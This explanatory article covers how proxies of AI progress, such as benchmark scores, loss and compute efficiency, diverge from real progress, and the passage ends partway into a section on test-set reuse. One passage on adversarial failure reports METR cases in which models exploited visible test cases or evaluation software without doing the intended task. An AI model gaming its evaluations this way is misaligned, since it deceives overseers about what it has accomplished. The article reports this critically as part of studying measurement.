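# Proxy measures of AI research progress, and when they stop tracking it

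## What proxies of AI progress measure, and how they can fail

Proxies of AI progress are quantities that people measure because they cannot measure progress itself. The best known are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Others include the prediction errors of small experimental models and the share of a company's code that AI systems write. Developers use these numbers to choose between methods, and forecasters extrapolate from them. Each proxy stands in for a target, and it is useful as long as the two move together.

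A score sometimes keeps rising while the ability it is meant to measure rises more slowly or not at all. Economists and social scientists described this problem in the 1970s in work on money supply and school tests, and machine learning researchers have long studied a version of it as overfitting.

### Three targets

The phrase "AI progress" covers at least three targets, and an argument about one of them often borrows its evidence from another.

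Capability is what the best existing systems can do. People usually judge it by benchmark scores, or by an index that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods. Researchers measure it as the fall in compute (the arithmetic operations used in training) that a model needs to reach a fixed performance. The everyday proxy is lower prediction error in a small experiment with fixed compute. The pace of research is how quickly useful findings arrive. Findings are hard to count in a way that others accept, so people count activity instead, such as code written, experiments run and tasks finished by AI agents.

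One kind of progress can easily occur without another. A company that trains the same kind of model with ten times the compute will probably get a more capable system without making any algorithmic progress. A method that halves the cost of training is algorithmic progress even if the company keeps the savings and its best model doesn't improve. And AI systems might write most of a laboratory's code without speeding up its findings, because a shortage of chips, not programmers, was delaying the experiments.

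### Data splits, loss and scaling curves

As a standard precaution against inflated scores, machine learning developers divide their data into three splits. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors on the training split. Developers then compare versions of the model on the validation split, for instance to decide how large to make it or when to stop training. They use the test split only to score the finished model. Validation and test data are both "held out", meaning that no model trains on them.

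The precaution guards against overfitting. A model with enough parameters can fit accidental patterns in its training data that will not recur, so its error on the training split keeps falling while its error on held-out data levels off or rises. Choosing between models can cause the same problem. If developers try five hundred versions and keep the one with the best validation score, their choice has adapted to the validation questions, even though no model trained on them. The third split, the test split, is therefore kept out of both training and selection. If a team looks at the test score, changes the model and looks again, it is using the test split as a second validation split, which researchers call test-set reuse.

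The error itself usually takes the form of a loss, a number that training tries to make small. For a language model, which predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the loss on a text of N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. At one quarter the loss is 1.39. Loss is handy in small experiments because it registers slight improvements in models that would fail nearly every question on a hard benchmark.

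A scaling curve is a fitted line that shows how loss or score changes with compute, model size or some other input. To draw one, researchers train a series of models with growing budgets, record the loss of each, and fit a formula. A common choice is L(C) = E + A × C^(−α), where C is compute, E is the floor that loss approaches as compute grows, and A and α are constants estimated from the data. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the loss above the floor. The horizontal distance between two methods' curves measures algorithmic progress. If the old method needs 10²¹ operations to reach a given loss and the new one needs 5 × 10²⁰, the new method is twice as efficient at that point. Where the curves are not parallel, the efficiency gain depends on the amount of compute.

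### Divergence in level, rate and rank

A proxy diverges from its target when the proxy improves while an independent measure of the target improves less, stalls or worsens. On a common scale, the proxy is P = T + b, where T is the target and b is the gap between them. Over any period, the change in P equals the change in T plus the change in b, so the trend in P matches the trend in T only if b stays constant.

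Take a system whose true standing rises by 4 points every half-year, and two proxies that both start 10 points too high.

| Half-year | Target | Proxy with a constant gap | Proxy with a growing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 44 | 54 | 57 |
| 3 | 48 | 58 | 64 |
| 4 | 52 | 62 | 71 |

The constant gap distorts only the level of the scores. Every score is too high, but b doesn't change, so the slope is still 4 points per half-year and the trend is correct. The growing gap distorts the rate, because the proxy climbs by 7 points per half-year and overstates the speed of progress by three quarters. Both proxies trace straight lines, so nobody could tell from the scores alone which column they were looking at. Only an independent measure of the target would show the difference.

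Divergence in rank means that a proxy places a worse model or method above a better one. Suppose model A's true score is 52 and model B's is 50, but the benchmark overstates A by 3 points and B by 9. B then leads by 59 to 55. This can happen even if neither error grows. B's error only has to exceed A's by more than the 2 points that separate the models, as it might if B's developer had prepared for the benchmark and A's had not.

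How much a proxy's errors matter depends on how the proxy is used. A forecaster can tolerate scores that are off by a constant amount, but a regulator whose rules take effect at a score of 60 needs the score itself to be accurate. A researcher choosing between two training methods needs only the correct ranking, and can ignore even a large error if it affects both methods equally.

### Why "twice as fast" needs an argument

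The table assumed that a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, which is not true of percentage scores. Suppose the best score on a benchmark goes from 80% to 90% in one year and from 90% to 95% in the next. In percentage points, progress slowed by half. In errors, it did not slow, because the number of wrong answers per hundred questions halved each year, from 20 to 10 to 5. On a log-odds scale (the logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones), the two steps are 0.81 and 0.75, so progress slowed a little. The test results fit all three descriptions equally well, so a reason for preferring one has to come from outside the test. For example, if each wrong answer takes someone an hour to fix, it makes sense to count errors.

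In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Vaintrob (2026) discusses what she calls grab-bag benchmarks, which score the fraction completed of an assorted set of tasks. These scores can roughly rank models and show that a model has passed some milestone, but they are very unreliable evidence that progress is slowing or that models are more than halfway to superhuman coding. Her example is FrontierMath, which she describes as a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A gain of 20 percentage points means the model solved 60 more problems. A new training method may have made it better at mathematics in general, or the 60 problems may have been similar and all required one skill it had lacked. The score is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at the problems. Even the ranking can be unreliable, because one model may solve more of the ordinary problems and another more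 of the hardest ones, as seemed to be true of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash when she wrote. Her point about units does not depend on expertise in benchmarking or statistics, though she says she has no real background in either.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that combining many benchmarks would help. One more degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the scale, and he thinks no existing measure of AI capability has that property. The ECI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes. These reference points are harmless conventions, like setting zero at the freezing point of water. But the spacing between models depends on the index's assumption that a model's score on any benchmark follows an S-shaped logistic curve in the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty.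 On that curve, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark and one that scores 27% is one unit below, so the two models are three units apart. A different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

Lewis grants that this would change details more than the broad picture. He worries more about the supply of benchmarks. Those released from 2024 onwards separate strong models from weak ones about one and a half times as sharply as older benchmarks do, and many test the kind of reasoning that newer models were trained for. Part of the acceleration that the ECI shows in 2024 could therefore come from the change in benchmarks. He calls his evidence for this far from conclusive. If he is right, this would be a divergence in rate that happened without any gaming.

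Some proxies have natural units. Vaintrob is less worried about estimates of real-world quantities, such as how much faster people work with AI help or the length of the tasks a model can complete. Compute also has natural units. If the compute needed to reach a given loss used to halve every sixteen months and now halves every eight, it is correct to say that efficiency at reaching that loss is improving "twice as fast", though this doesn't show whether the loss is worth reaching.

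### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The general problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. Central banks wanted to control inflation and targeted the money supply because the two had moved together, but the relationship broke down once they did so. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote his original formulation that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Goodhart (2006) repeated it in an article on inflation in the euro area. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase. In it, "target" means whatever people aim at, so a proxy becomes the target when people aim at it.

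The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion, arguably earlier. His law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test.

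Goodhart's remark concerns a relationship between a proxy and its target that stops holding, so the proxy is no longer informative. Campbell's law also predicts that the measured activity itself will get worse, because people will neglect whatever the proxy leaves out. Both problems grow with optimisation pressure, meaning how hard people or AI agents have searched for ways to raise the proxy.

### Four mechanisms

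Neither law explains why the relationship fails. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

**Regressional failure** occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise. Suppose a laboratory tries 100 changes to its training method. Their true gains are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, so about half of them do harm. The laboratory measures each change once, with independent, normally distributed noise that also has a standard deviation of 1 point. Variances add, so the measured gains have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner shows a gain of about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5 points. But true differences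 account for only half of the measured variance, so the best estimate of any change's true gain is half its measured gain, or about 1.8 points for the winner. The rest of the winner's measured gain is luck, even with no cheating or leaked test questions.

Testing more changes widens the gap between measured and true gain. With 10,000 changes instead of 100, the winner's measured gain is about 5.4 points and its expected true gain is about 2.7. The laboratory finds a better method, but the overstatement grows from 1.8 points to 2.7. Averaging four independent runs of each change narrows the gap. With 100 changes measured this way, the winner's measured gain is 2.8 points, of which about 2.2 are real.

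Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect cannot be avoided. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest of the four to beat, with the advice "just use Bayes", which here means halving the winner's score. Halving does correct the estimate of how much the laboratory has gained. But Manheim and Garrabrant are right about the choice of which change to adopt, because halving every score leaves the order the same, and the change with the largest true gain (about 2.5 points, on average) often loses to a luckier one. The correction also requires knowing how large the noise is. Only 16% of the 445 benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to Ulurmak and Kurban's *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on evaluating language models.

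The effect of optimising a measure depends on how often very large errors occur, as well as on the overall size of the noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. It separates a weak form of the law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. Long tails make harm more likely. Suppose the laboratory's experiments also have a software bug that affects one run in a thousand and inflates the result by 20 to 100 points. If the laboratory tests 100 changes, the bug will probably not appear, and the winner's expected true gain falls only from 1.8 to about 1.6. If it tests 10,000, the bug will appear about ten times. The winner will then almost certainly be the change whose result the bug inflated most,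 and its expected true gain will be close to zero, which is worse than testing only 100 changes.

In an **extremal** failure, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range, but selection pushes it into a range where the relationship is different. In one variant, the relationship was always more complicated than assumed, but the complications were too small to notice in the range people had examined. In the other, conditions change past some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

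A benchmark with wrong answers in its key would behave similarly. Suppose 3% of the official answers are wrong. Among models that score between 30% and 90%, a higher score is decent evidence of greater skill. But a model with perfect skill would score about 97%, and a model could score higher only by reproducing some of the mistakes, perhaps because the answer key was in its training data. A contest for the top score would reward this, and the pattern at ordinary scores would give no warning of it. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

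**Causal.** A proxy can correlate with a goal without causing it, and then raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from chatbot training, where developers often use a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human judges. Suppose that good answers tend to be long because informative answers are both good and long. The reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and selecting answers by its score then yields longer answers that are no better.

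Similarly, if two tests correlate and a teacher drills pupils in general test-taking technique, scores may rise on both while the correlation between them weakens. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that causal failure, unlike regressional and extremal failure, can occur without noise or any misunderstanding of the original relationship, because the intervention itself breaks it.

**Adversarial.** The last mechanism needs a second party with goals of its own. In the standard (and possibly apocryphal) story, the British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people began to breed cobras. Campbell's law belongs here too, since the contractors in Texarkana knew how their employer would measure them. In AI, the second party can be the model. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this mechanism aside because the models in its experiments were too weak for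 such strategies, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. Models have since become stronger, and Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, on cases in which models exploited visible test cases or the evaluation software without doing the intended task. They add that these examples come from particular tasks and set-ups, and so don't provide an estimate of how common the behaviour is.

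The mechanisms often occur together and can look alike from outside. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* expected causal failure to behave much like regressional failure in its own data. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore treat the four categories as candidate explanations, each of which needs evidence of its mechanism, not just of the symptom. For example, a model might score 85% on a public benchmark and 75% on newly written questions of similar difficulty. If the developer picked the version with the luckiest score, the rejected versions should show a smaller gap or none. If the developer trained every version on the benchmark's style of question, they should all show about the same gap. If the model found the answer file during the test, the record of its actions may show it.

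## Three views of what a rising score shows

Researchers on all sides accept that scores can mislead in the ways Manheim and Garrabrant describe. They disagree about how much damage this does, which uses of a score remain valid, and what to look at instead. The ranking view is that benchmarks track progress because they rank models correctly, even when the scores themselves are wrong. The validity view is that competition for a score makes it meaningless, and that many benchmarks never measured what their names claim. The outcome view is that tests are the wrong way to measure progress, which people should judge by research results, spending and staff time. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form.

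### The common task method

AI researchers made benchmarks their standard measure of progress partly to win back funders. Early researchers had promised a great deal and had no agreed way to show what they had delivered. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how, in 1966, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked a group of students to build "a significant portion of a visual system" in one summer. By the mid-1980s, many government agencies and companies were reluctant to pay for AI research.

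Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA (the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency), proposed stricter evaluation, according to *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*. He enlisted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to prepare shared speech datasets, and he judged his speech recognition programme by how well systems did on them. One of these datasets, TIMIT, contains ten sentences from each of 630 speakers and came with a training and test split. This approach is now called the common task framework. Everyone works on the same narrowly defined problem with the same public training data, and success means performing well on held-out data.

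The chapter quotes Kenneth Church, who wrote that funding could start because the project was "glamour-and-deceit-proof", and could continue because funders could see progress over time. Church also noticed a less obvious benefit. Researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Frequent testing speeds up research, but if researchers use the same held-out data each time, they are also reusing the test set.

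Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives a less happy account of this history. According to the article, DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, showed that the leading AI systems could not beat supposedly "dumb" statistical methods, and the result helped bring on a 25-year slump in AI research. The two accounts are compatible if the slump was in older, knowledge-based AI and the statistical methods benefited from doing well on the test. Either way, the benchmark was influential because it ranked one approach above another.

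The method spread well beyond speech. In 1998 researchers released MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and one of the researchers kept a public table of results for several years. By early 1999 the simplest method in the table misread 12% of the digits and the best misread 0.7%. Current methods misread about 0.13%, so the test no longer distinguishes between good methods. ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, was the basis of a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017 and became the main benchmark of the deep learning era. In 2024 John Jumper and Demis Hassabis won a Nobel Prize for models that far outperformed earlier ones in CASP, a long-running contest in predicting the structure of proteins. Freiesleben and Zezulka call it the first Nobel for benchmark-driven research.

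### The ranking view

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt gives the fullest defence of benchmarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). He lists critics' complaints that fixed tests narrow research, competition encourages gaming, and results often fail to carry over to the real world. "All of this is true," he writes in an essay on the book for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. But he thinks an explanation of why benchmarks worked anyway is missing.

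Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Image classifiers really did improve, even though by the rules of statistics benchmarks should have failed because researchers put their test splits on the internet for everyone to use. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, and each paper may rest on many unreported attempts.

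Hardt argues that the order of models replicates even though their scores do not. Popular image classifiers rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and the ImageNet order carries over well to many other datasets. It even held on ImageNot, a dataset that researchers designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. Koyejo notes in *Compass and certificate* that when another group built a new ImageNet test set, accuracy fell by eleven to fourteen percentage points but the order barely changed. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main thing other researchers can take from a benchmark.

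Suppose the record on a benchmark goes from 70% to 75% and then to 80%, each time with a new method. On the ranking view, the 75% method is better than the 70% one, the 80% method is better still, and this order will probably hold on other data. It doesn't follow that the two steps were equally large, or that the best method would get 80% of anything else right. Researchers can make progress without knowing either of those things, because progress comes from a long series of choices between methods, and each choice requires only the correct order.

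Even for image classifiers, the evidence is stronger for comparisons between models that are far apart in accuracy than between models that are close. If a hundred models range from 60% to 90% accuracy, their rankings on two tests can agree almost perfectly even though models half a point apart often swap places. Claims of a new record often depend on a gap of about half a point.

Hardt is also less confident about language models. Developers train them on huge collections of web text, so outsiders don't know how much a model has trained on the kind of question in a test. A worse model may score higher because it was better prepared. Hardt proposes briefly training every model on the same task-specific data before the test, to give them all the same preparation. This is practical when developers release a model's parameters, but for the leading commercial models, outsiders usually need the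 developer's cooperation.

Another problem with combining many tasks into one ranking is that adding weak models can change which model leads. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average place, and model A beats model B on two tasks out of three. A's average is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Now add two weak models that lose to B on every task and lose to A on the first two, but beat A on the third. A falls from second place to fourth on that task, and its average becomes 2. B's average is still 1.67, so B takes the lead, although neither model's answers have changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the top contenders in this way. The reversal could not happen if A beat B on every task, so benchmarks with more varied tasks are more prone to it. Averaging the raw scores would prevent it, but would assume that a point is worth the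 same on every task, which brings back the problem of units.

Finally, as models overtake the people who evaluate them, developers increasingly use other models to judge answers, and these judges tend to favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct for this bias using a small set of answers that people have checked. But when the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of checked answers would.

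Quanta sums up Hardt's view as a belief that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". His defence is therefore mostly about the past. For the future, he claims that rankings of language models can be trustworthy if researchers equalise preparation and take care over how they combine tasks. Evidence that models that led on a benchmark regularly fell behind on fresh questions, even after equal preparation, would count against his defence, because the order would then be no more reliable than the scores. The defence also lacks a full explanation. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a research page from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes it as unclear why benchmarks should give valid rankings after such heavy use. Until researchers know why the order of image classifiers was so stable, it is hard to predict which other models will behave the same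 way.

### The validity view

Critics of benchmarks claim that competition ruins good tests and that many tests were never good. They don't always separate these claims, though either could be true without the other.

*Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that competition on public benchmarks leads developers to organise their work around them. The questions, or practice at that style of question, then end up in training, and the score rises whether or not the model has become better at anything else. The article cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which disclosed that several standard benchmarks had accidentally been included in the training data. It also compares AI developers with Volkswagen, whose engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed the car's performance during it. A model, however, can adapt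 to test conditions without anyone intending it. Harder or secret questions help until developers start competing on those too.

The article accepts that some leaderboard gains were real. It recommends using several measures at once and retiring each one by a set date unless someone shows that it still tracks what it was meant to track. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) grants that benchmarks sped up research but blames their popularity for the chase after record scores. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that raising a score is expensive, but that developers have a much clearer recipe for it than anyone has for creating a meaningful benchmark at the frontier.

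Taking a benchmark does not normally change a model's parameters, so the article in Issues in Science and Technology goes too far when it describes models as adapting to a test while they are taking it. The adaptation usually happens later, when a developer trains the next version with the results in mind, so it depends on decisions that developers could make differently. The article's claim that the decay of measures is inevitable is also hard to test, because its supporters can always say that a benchmark that still works has not yet faced enough pressure. ImageNet is a difficult case for them because the ranking of models survived even though researchers competed on it intensely for most of a decade.

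The claim that many tests were never good concerns construct validity, a term from psychology for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. An IQ test records answers to particular questions, and getting from those answers to a statement about intelligence takes further argument. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the same reasoning to benchmarks and write it as

M ∧ A → I

where M is the measurement, A is a set of assumptions and I is the conclusion that someone wants to draw. The score supports the conclusion only together with the assumptions, so a critic can accept the score and still reject the conclusion.

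The most modest conclusion is about further questions of the same kind. A benchmark with n questions gives a model f the average error

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is the official answer and ℓ is the penalty for the model's answer. This estimates the average error that the model would make on an unlimited supply of such questions. The estimate is sound if the test questions are independent of the model (which rules out using them in training), if they are a random sample from one fixed population, and if there are enough of them. Freiesleben and Zezulka call these conditions internal validity. When they hold, a researcher may also conclude that one model is better than another at this particular problem.

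A benchmark's name usually suggests a broader ability than the benchmark tests. People use ImageNet scores as evidence about image classification in general, but 118 of the contest's 1,000 categories are dog breeds and only three are kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). A higher score shows better image classification in general only if the categories represent that task well enough (content validity) and other reasonable tests of the task agree (external validity). Adding more photographs of the same categories would make the estimate more precise but would not help meet either condition.

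Raji and colleagues applied this argument to general-purpose tests in 2021. As Freiesleben and Zezulka report it, they held that a benchmark can faithfully represent only a well-specified task, and that many general language benchmarks, such as SuperGLUE, fail this condition. People can collect examples of English-to-German translation and argue about whether the collection is balanced, but "general language understanding" has no agreed boundary, so nobody can say what a balanced collection would contain. If Raji and colleagues are right, the developer of such a benchmark has to narrow the claim about what it measures to a task that someone can sample, because writing better questions won't fix the problem.

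Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend a four-step procedure from educational testing: state the conclusion, list the conditions it needs, gather evidence for and against them, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The procedure could be applied to the claim that a score of 87% on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, shows "graduate-level reasoning". Reuel (2025) objects to this claim in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*

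The disputed conclusion is that the model reasons like a graduate student. This follows only if the questions require reasoning and not just recall, they cover a fair range of what graduate students reason about, and the model had not seen them in training. The evidence for these conditions is thin. GPQA has 448 questions from three domains, and Reuel says that they don't test reasoning at all. That seems too strong, since a multiple-choice question can take several steps to solve. But the score records only which option the model chose, so it doesn't show whether the model worked out the answer or remembered it. If the questions count as a random sample, the score also has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. The score therefore supports a narrower claim, something like "the model answers between 84% and 90% of questions of this kind correctly, assuming it had not seen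 them before". Most of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed gave no such range.

The same reasoning applies to low scores. In the Fragile Families Challenge, every model did badly at predicting events in young people's lives. Some wondered whether lives are unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that researchers can't conclude this until they rule out more ordinary explanations, such as a small sample or missing information about the families. Similarly, a benchmark score that stops rising doesn't show that AI progress has stopped.

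Different evidence would count against each of the validity view's two claims. The claim about competition would be in doubt if scores on heavily contested benchmarks kept agreeing with fresh, independent tests. The claim about names would weaken if differently designed tests of one ability, such as reasoning, agreed closely with one another and less closely with tests of other abilities. Psychologists call these two patterns convergent and divergent validity. Tests of language models need to show both, because bigger models tend to improve at most things together, and two reasoning tests might agree only because both reflect model size.

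### The outcome view

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks provide too little information about whether AI systems are speeding up AI research. Most tests of research ability consist of software engineering tasks, but researchers also have to think of ideas, decide which to pursue and interpret results. Their projects have unclear goals, run for longer than test tasks, depend on other projects and produce messy feedback. Benchmarks also usually score an AI agent working alone, although AI may enter research mainly through teams of people and machines. A rising score can therefore show that automated research is getting closer, but not how far away it is.

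*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) makes a similar point about METR's time horizon, which rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person and tests whether a model can complete them. Like most benchmarks, it uses tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. In a workplace, people often have to work out what the task is, negotiate with others while they do it, and then argue about whether they did it well. The horizon is also less precise than its curve suggests. METR estimated in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks, twice the figure for the previous leader, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

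Better tests might solve some of these problems, but no test of a model on its own can answer questions about the organisation that uses it. Chan and colleagues want to know whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, and whether people still understand and check what their laboratories produce. A model's 90% score on a coding benchmark doesn't show how much of its code the laboratory checks.

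Chan and colleagues therefore propose measuring the research process directly, with fourteen metrics that include how researchers spend their time, how much of the budget goes on compute and how much AI takes part in important decisions. They reason that if AI systems take over research work, the organisation around them will change. Staff may write less code and spend more time checking it, and money may move from salaries to computer chips. A developer can raise a test score by training a model on similar questions, but that would not change how its staff spend their time.

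Chan and colleagues treat tests as an early indicator that needs support from other evidence, and nothing in their paper goes as far as calling tests the wrong instrument. The first of their fourteen metrics is performance on benchmarks of AI research tasks, which they rate as highly feasible because companies already report such results. By contrast, time-tracking requires new software and raises privacy concerns, and comparing teams with and without AI requires recruiting expensive experts.

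These measures are proxies too. Suppose a laboratory spends $600 million a year on compute and $400 million on staff, so compute accounts for 60% of its spending. If it doubles its compute budget to train a larger model, the share rises to 75%, and an outside observer might take this as a sign of automation even if every researcher works exactly as before. The measures are also subject to Campbell's law. If a regulator stepped in once the number of human researchers fell below some level, a company could keep people on the payroll with little to do.

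The yearly gain in compute efficiency, the usual measure of algorithmic progress, comes closest to measuring a research result. It tracks how much less compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Chan and colleagues say that it "directly tracks AI progress", but they set that level by scores on capability tests, so any doubt about the tests also applies to the efficiency figure. For example, a developer who adds practice questions in a benchmark's style to the training data might reach last year's score with half of last year's compute. The metric would then show a doubling of efficiency, even if the method were no more efficient at anything else.

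Chan and colleagues accept that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, but argue that different metrics can make up for one another's weaknesses. This works if the weaknesses are unrelated. In the example of the larger model, the share of spending on compute and the compute per researcher would both rise for the same reason, which is unrelated to automation. Two metrics that rise together because of a common cause provide little more evidence than one. How staff divide their time would be a more useful check, because buying chips does not by itself change it.

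Anyone can run a public benchmark on a released model, but only the laboratory knows how its staff spend their time. Chan and colleagues note that companies with strong benchmark results will probably publish them for marketing and recruiting, and may leave out weak ones. Companies would be tempted to do the same with internal data, where outsiders would find omissions harder to notice. For the most sensitive figures, the paper suggests confidential reports to governments or auditors.

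The outcome view would lose much of its appeal if benchmark scores predicted these measures well. Running a test costs far less than auditing a laboratory, so there would be little reason to do both. The view would also be harder to defend if the measures kept contradicting one another and there was no way to tell which was right.

### What each view predicts

Koyejo thinks that defenders and critics of benchmarks are mostly talking about different uses. In his view, the defenders are right that a benchmark can serve as a compass, which shows which of two models is better. The critics are right to doubt its use as a certificate, which is meant to show that a model is good enough for some purpose. He cites interviews by Hardy and colleagues in which practitioners of every kind said they used benchmarks to compare models, but those who worked on products and policy often found them inadequate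 for substantive decisions. A team misled by a comparison wastes some of its own time and compute, whereas a mistaken certificate can expose the public to a system that was not ready.

This settles much of the argument, but not all of it. Koyejo stresses that a compass can fail, because the ranking of models becomes wrong when some developers train for the test more than others. And people who ask how fast AI is progressing want a rate, which neither a compass nor a certificate gives. The views still lead to different predictions about four things.

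The three views differ on how much it matters that a held-out test is reused. On the ranking view, repeated use may inflate scores, but the order of models lasts far longer than statistical theory suggests. On the validity view, the order will fail too, and sooner where more money depends on the result. Keeping a test secret also doesn't help if it measured the wrong thing from the start. Reuse matters less on the outcome view, because even a test unaffected by it leaves out most of what researchers do. Evidence about reuse alone can't settle the matter for language models, because contamination and training on the test task can change the order of models even on a benchmark that researchers have hardly used.

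**Whether gains transfer.** On the ranking view, a method that wins on one dataset should usually win on others, though by a different margin. On the validity view, gains should transfer only where the new task calls for the same skills, and gains that came from test preparation should shrink or vanish elsewhere. On the outcome view, gains should shrink most between tests and workplaces, where the task is no longer self-contained. These predictions can all be true of different gains, so the useful evidence is about which kinds of improvement last through which kinds of change.

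The three views differ on where divergence would show. On the ranking view, the shape of a single score curve matters little, and the sign to look for is models changing places between two tests. On the validity view, *Issues in Science and Technology* lists four warning signs: sudden saturation, shrinking differences between the top models, evidence of contamination, and a gap between scores and real-world results. The first two are visible in the scores, but success also produces them, because scores bunch together near the ceiling when every leading model has mastered a task. On the outcome view, people need a second series of measurements from outside the test.

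According to thezvi, in *AI #197*, OpenAI recently published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a way to understand progress. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2. Base models have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. Tracking perplexity avoids the grab-bag of tasks that Vaintrob complains about in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, but showing what a given fall in perplexity allows a model to do would still take outside evidence.

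The three views differ on whether scores show anything about the speed of research. On the ranking view they probably do, because a model that ranks higher on research tasks should be a more useful assistant, though by an unknown amount. On the validity view it depends on what the test samples, so a test made up of software tasks supports conclusions only about software. On the outcome view, scores can climb steeply while research speeds up only a little, because faster coding does not relieve a shortage of chips or of people to check the results.

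## How quickly does repeated use wear out a held-out test?

Statistical theory tightly limits how misleading a reused test can be only if developers settle on all their models before seeing any scores, which is unrealistic. If they see scores along the way, a test could in theory become worthless quickly. The tests that researchers have checked held up much better than that.

### Models fixed in advance

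A score on n questions estimates a model's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the two differ by more than ε:

Pr(|test − true| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

With k models, the chance that at least one of them misses by more than ε is no greater than the sum of the k separate chances, which is 2k·e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a tolerated risk δ and solving for ε gives

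ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k test scores are within ε of their true values. The table lists ε in percentage points at δ = 0.05, for a test the size of GPQA and for a larger one.

| Models tested | 448 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 10.9 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.0 | 3.0 |

These figures are worst-case bounds, so they are larger than the usual margin of error for a single score. The number of models has little effect because the error bound depends only on its logarithm. With 10,000 questions, testing a million models instead of a thousand raises the bound by only 0.7 points. The number of questions matters much more, though halving the error takes four times as many.

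### How feedback breaks the guarantee

The formula assumes that nobody chose any of the k models in response to earlier scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how badly the formula can fail when someone does. The example below is a slightly stronger version of the one in that paper.

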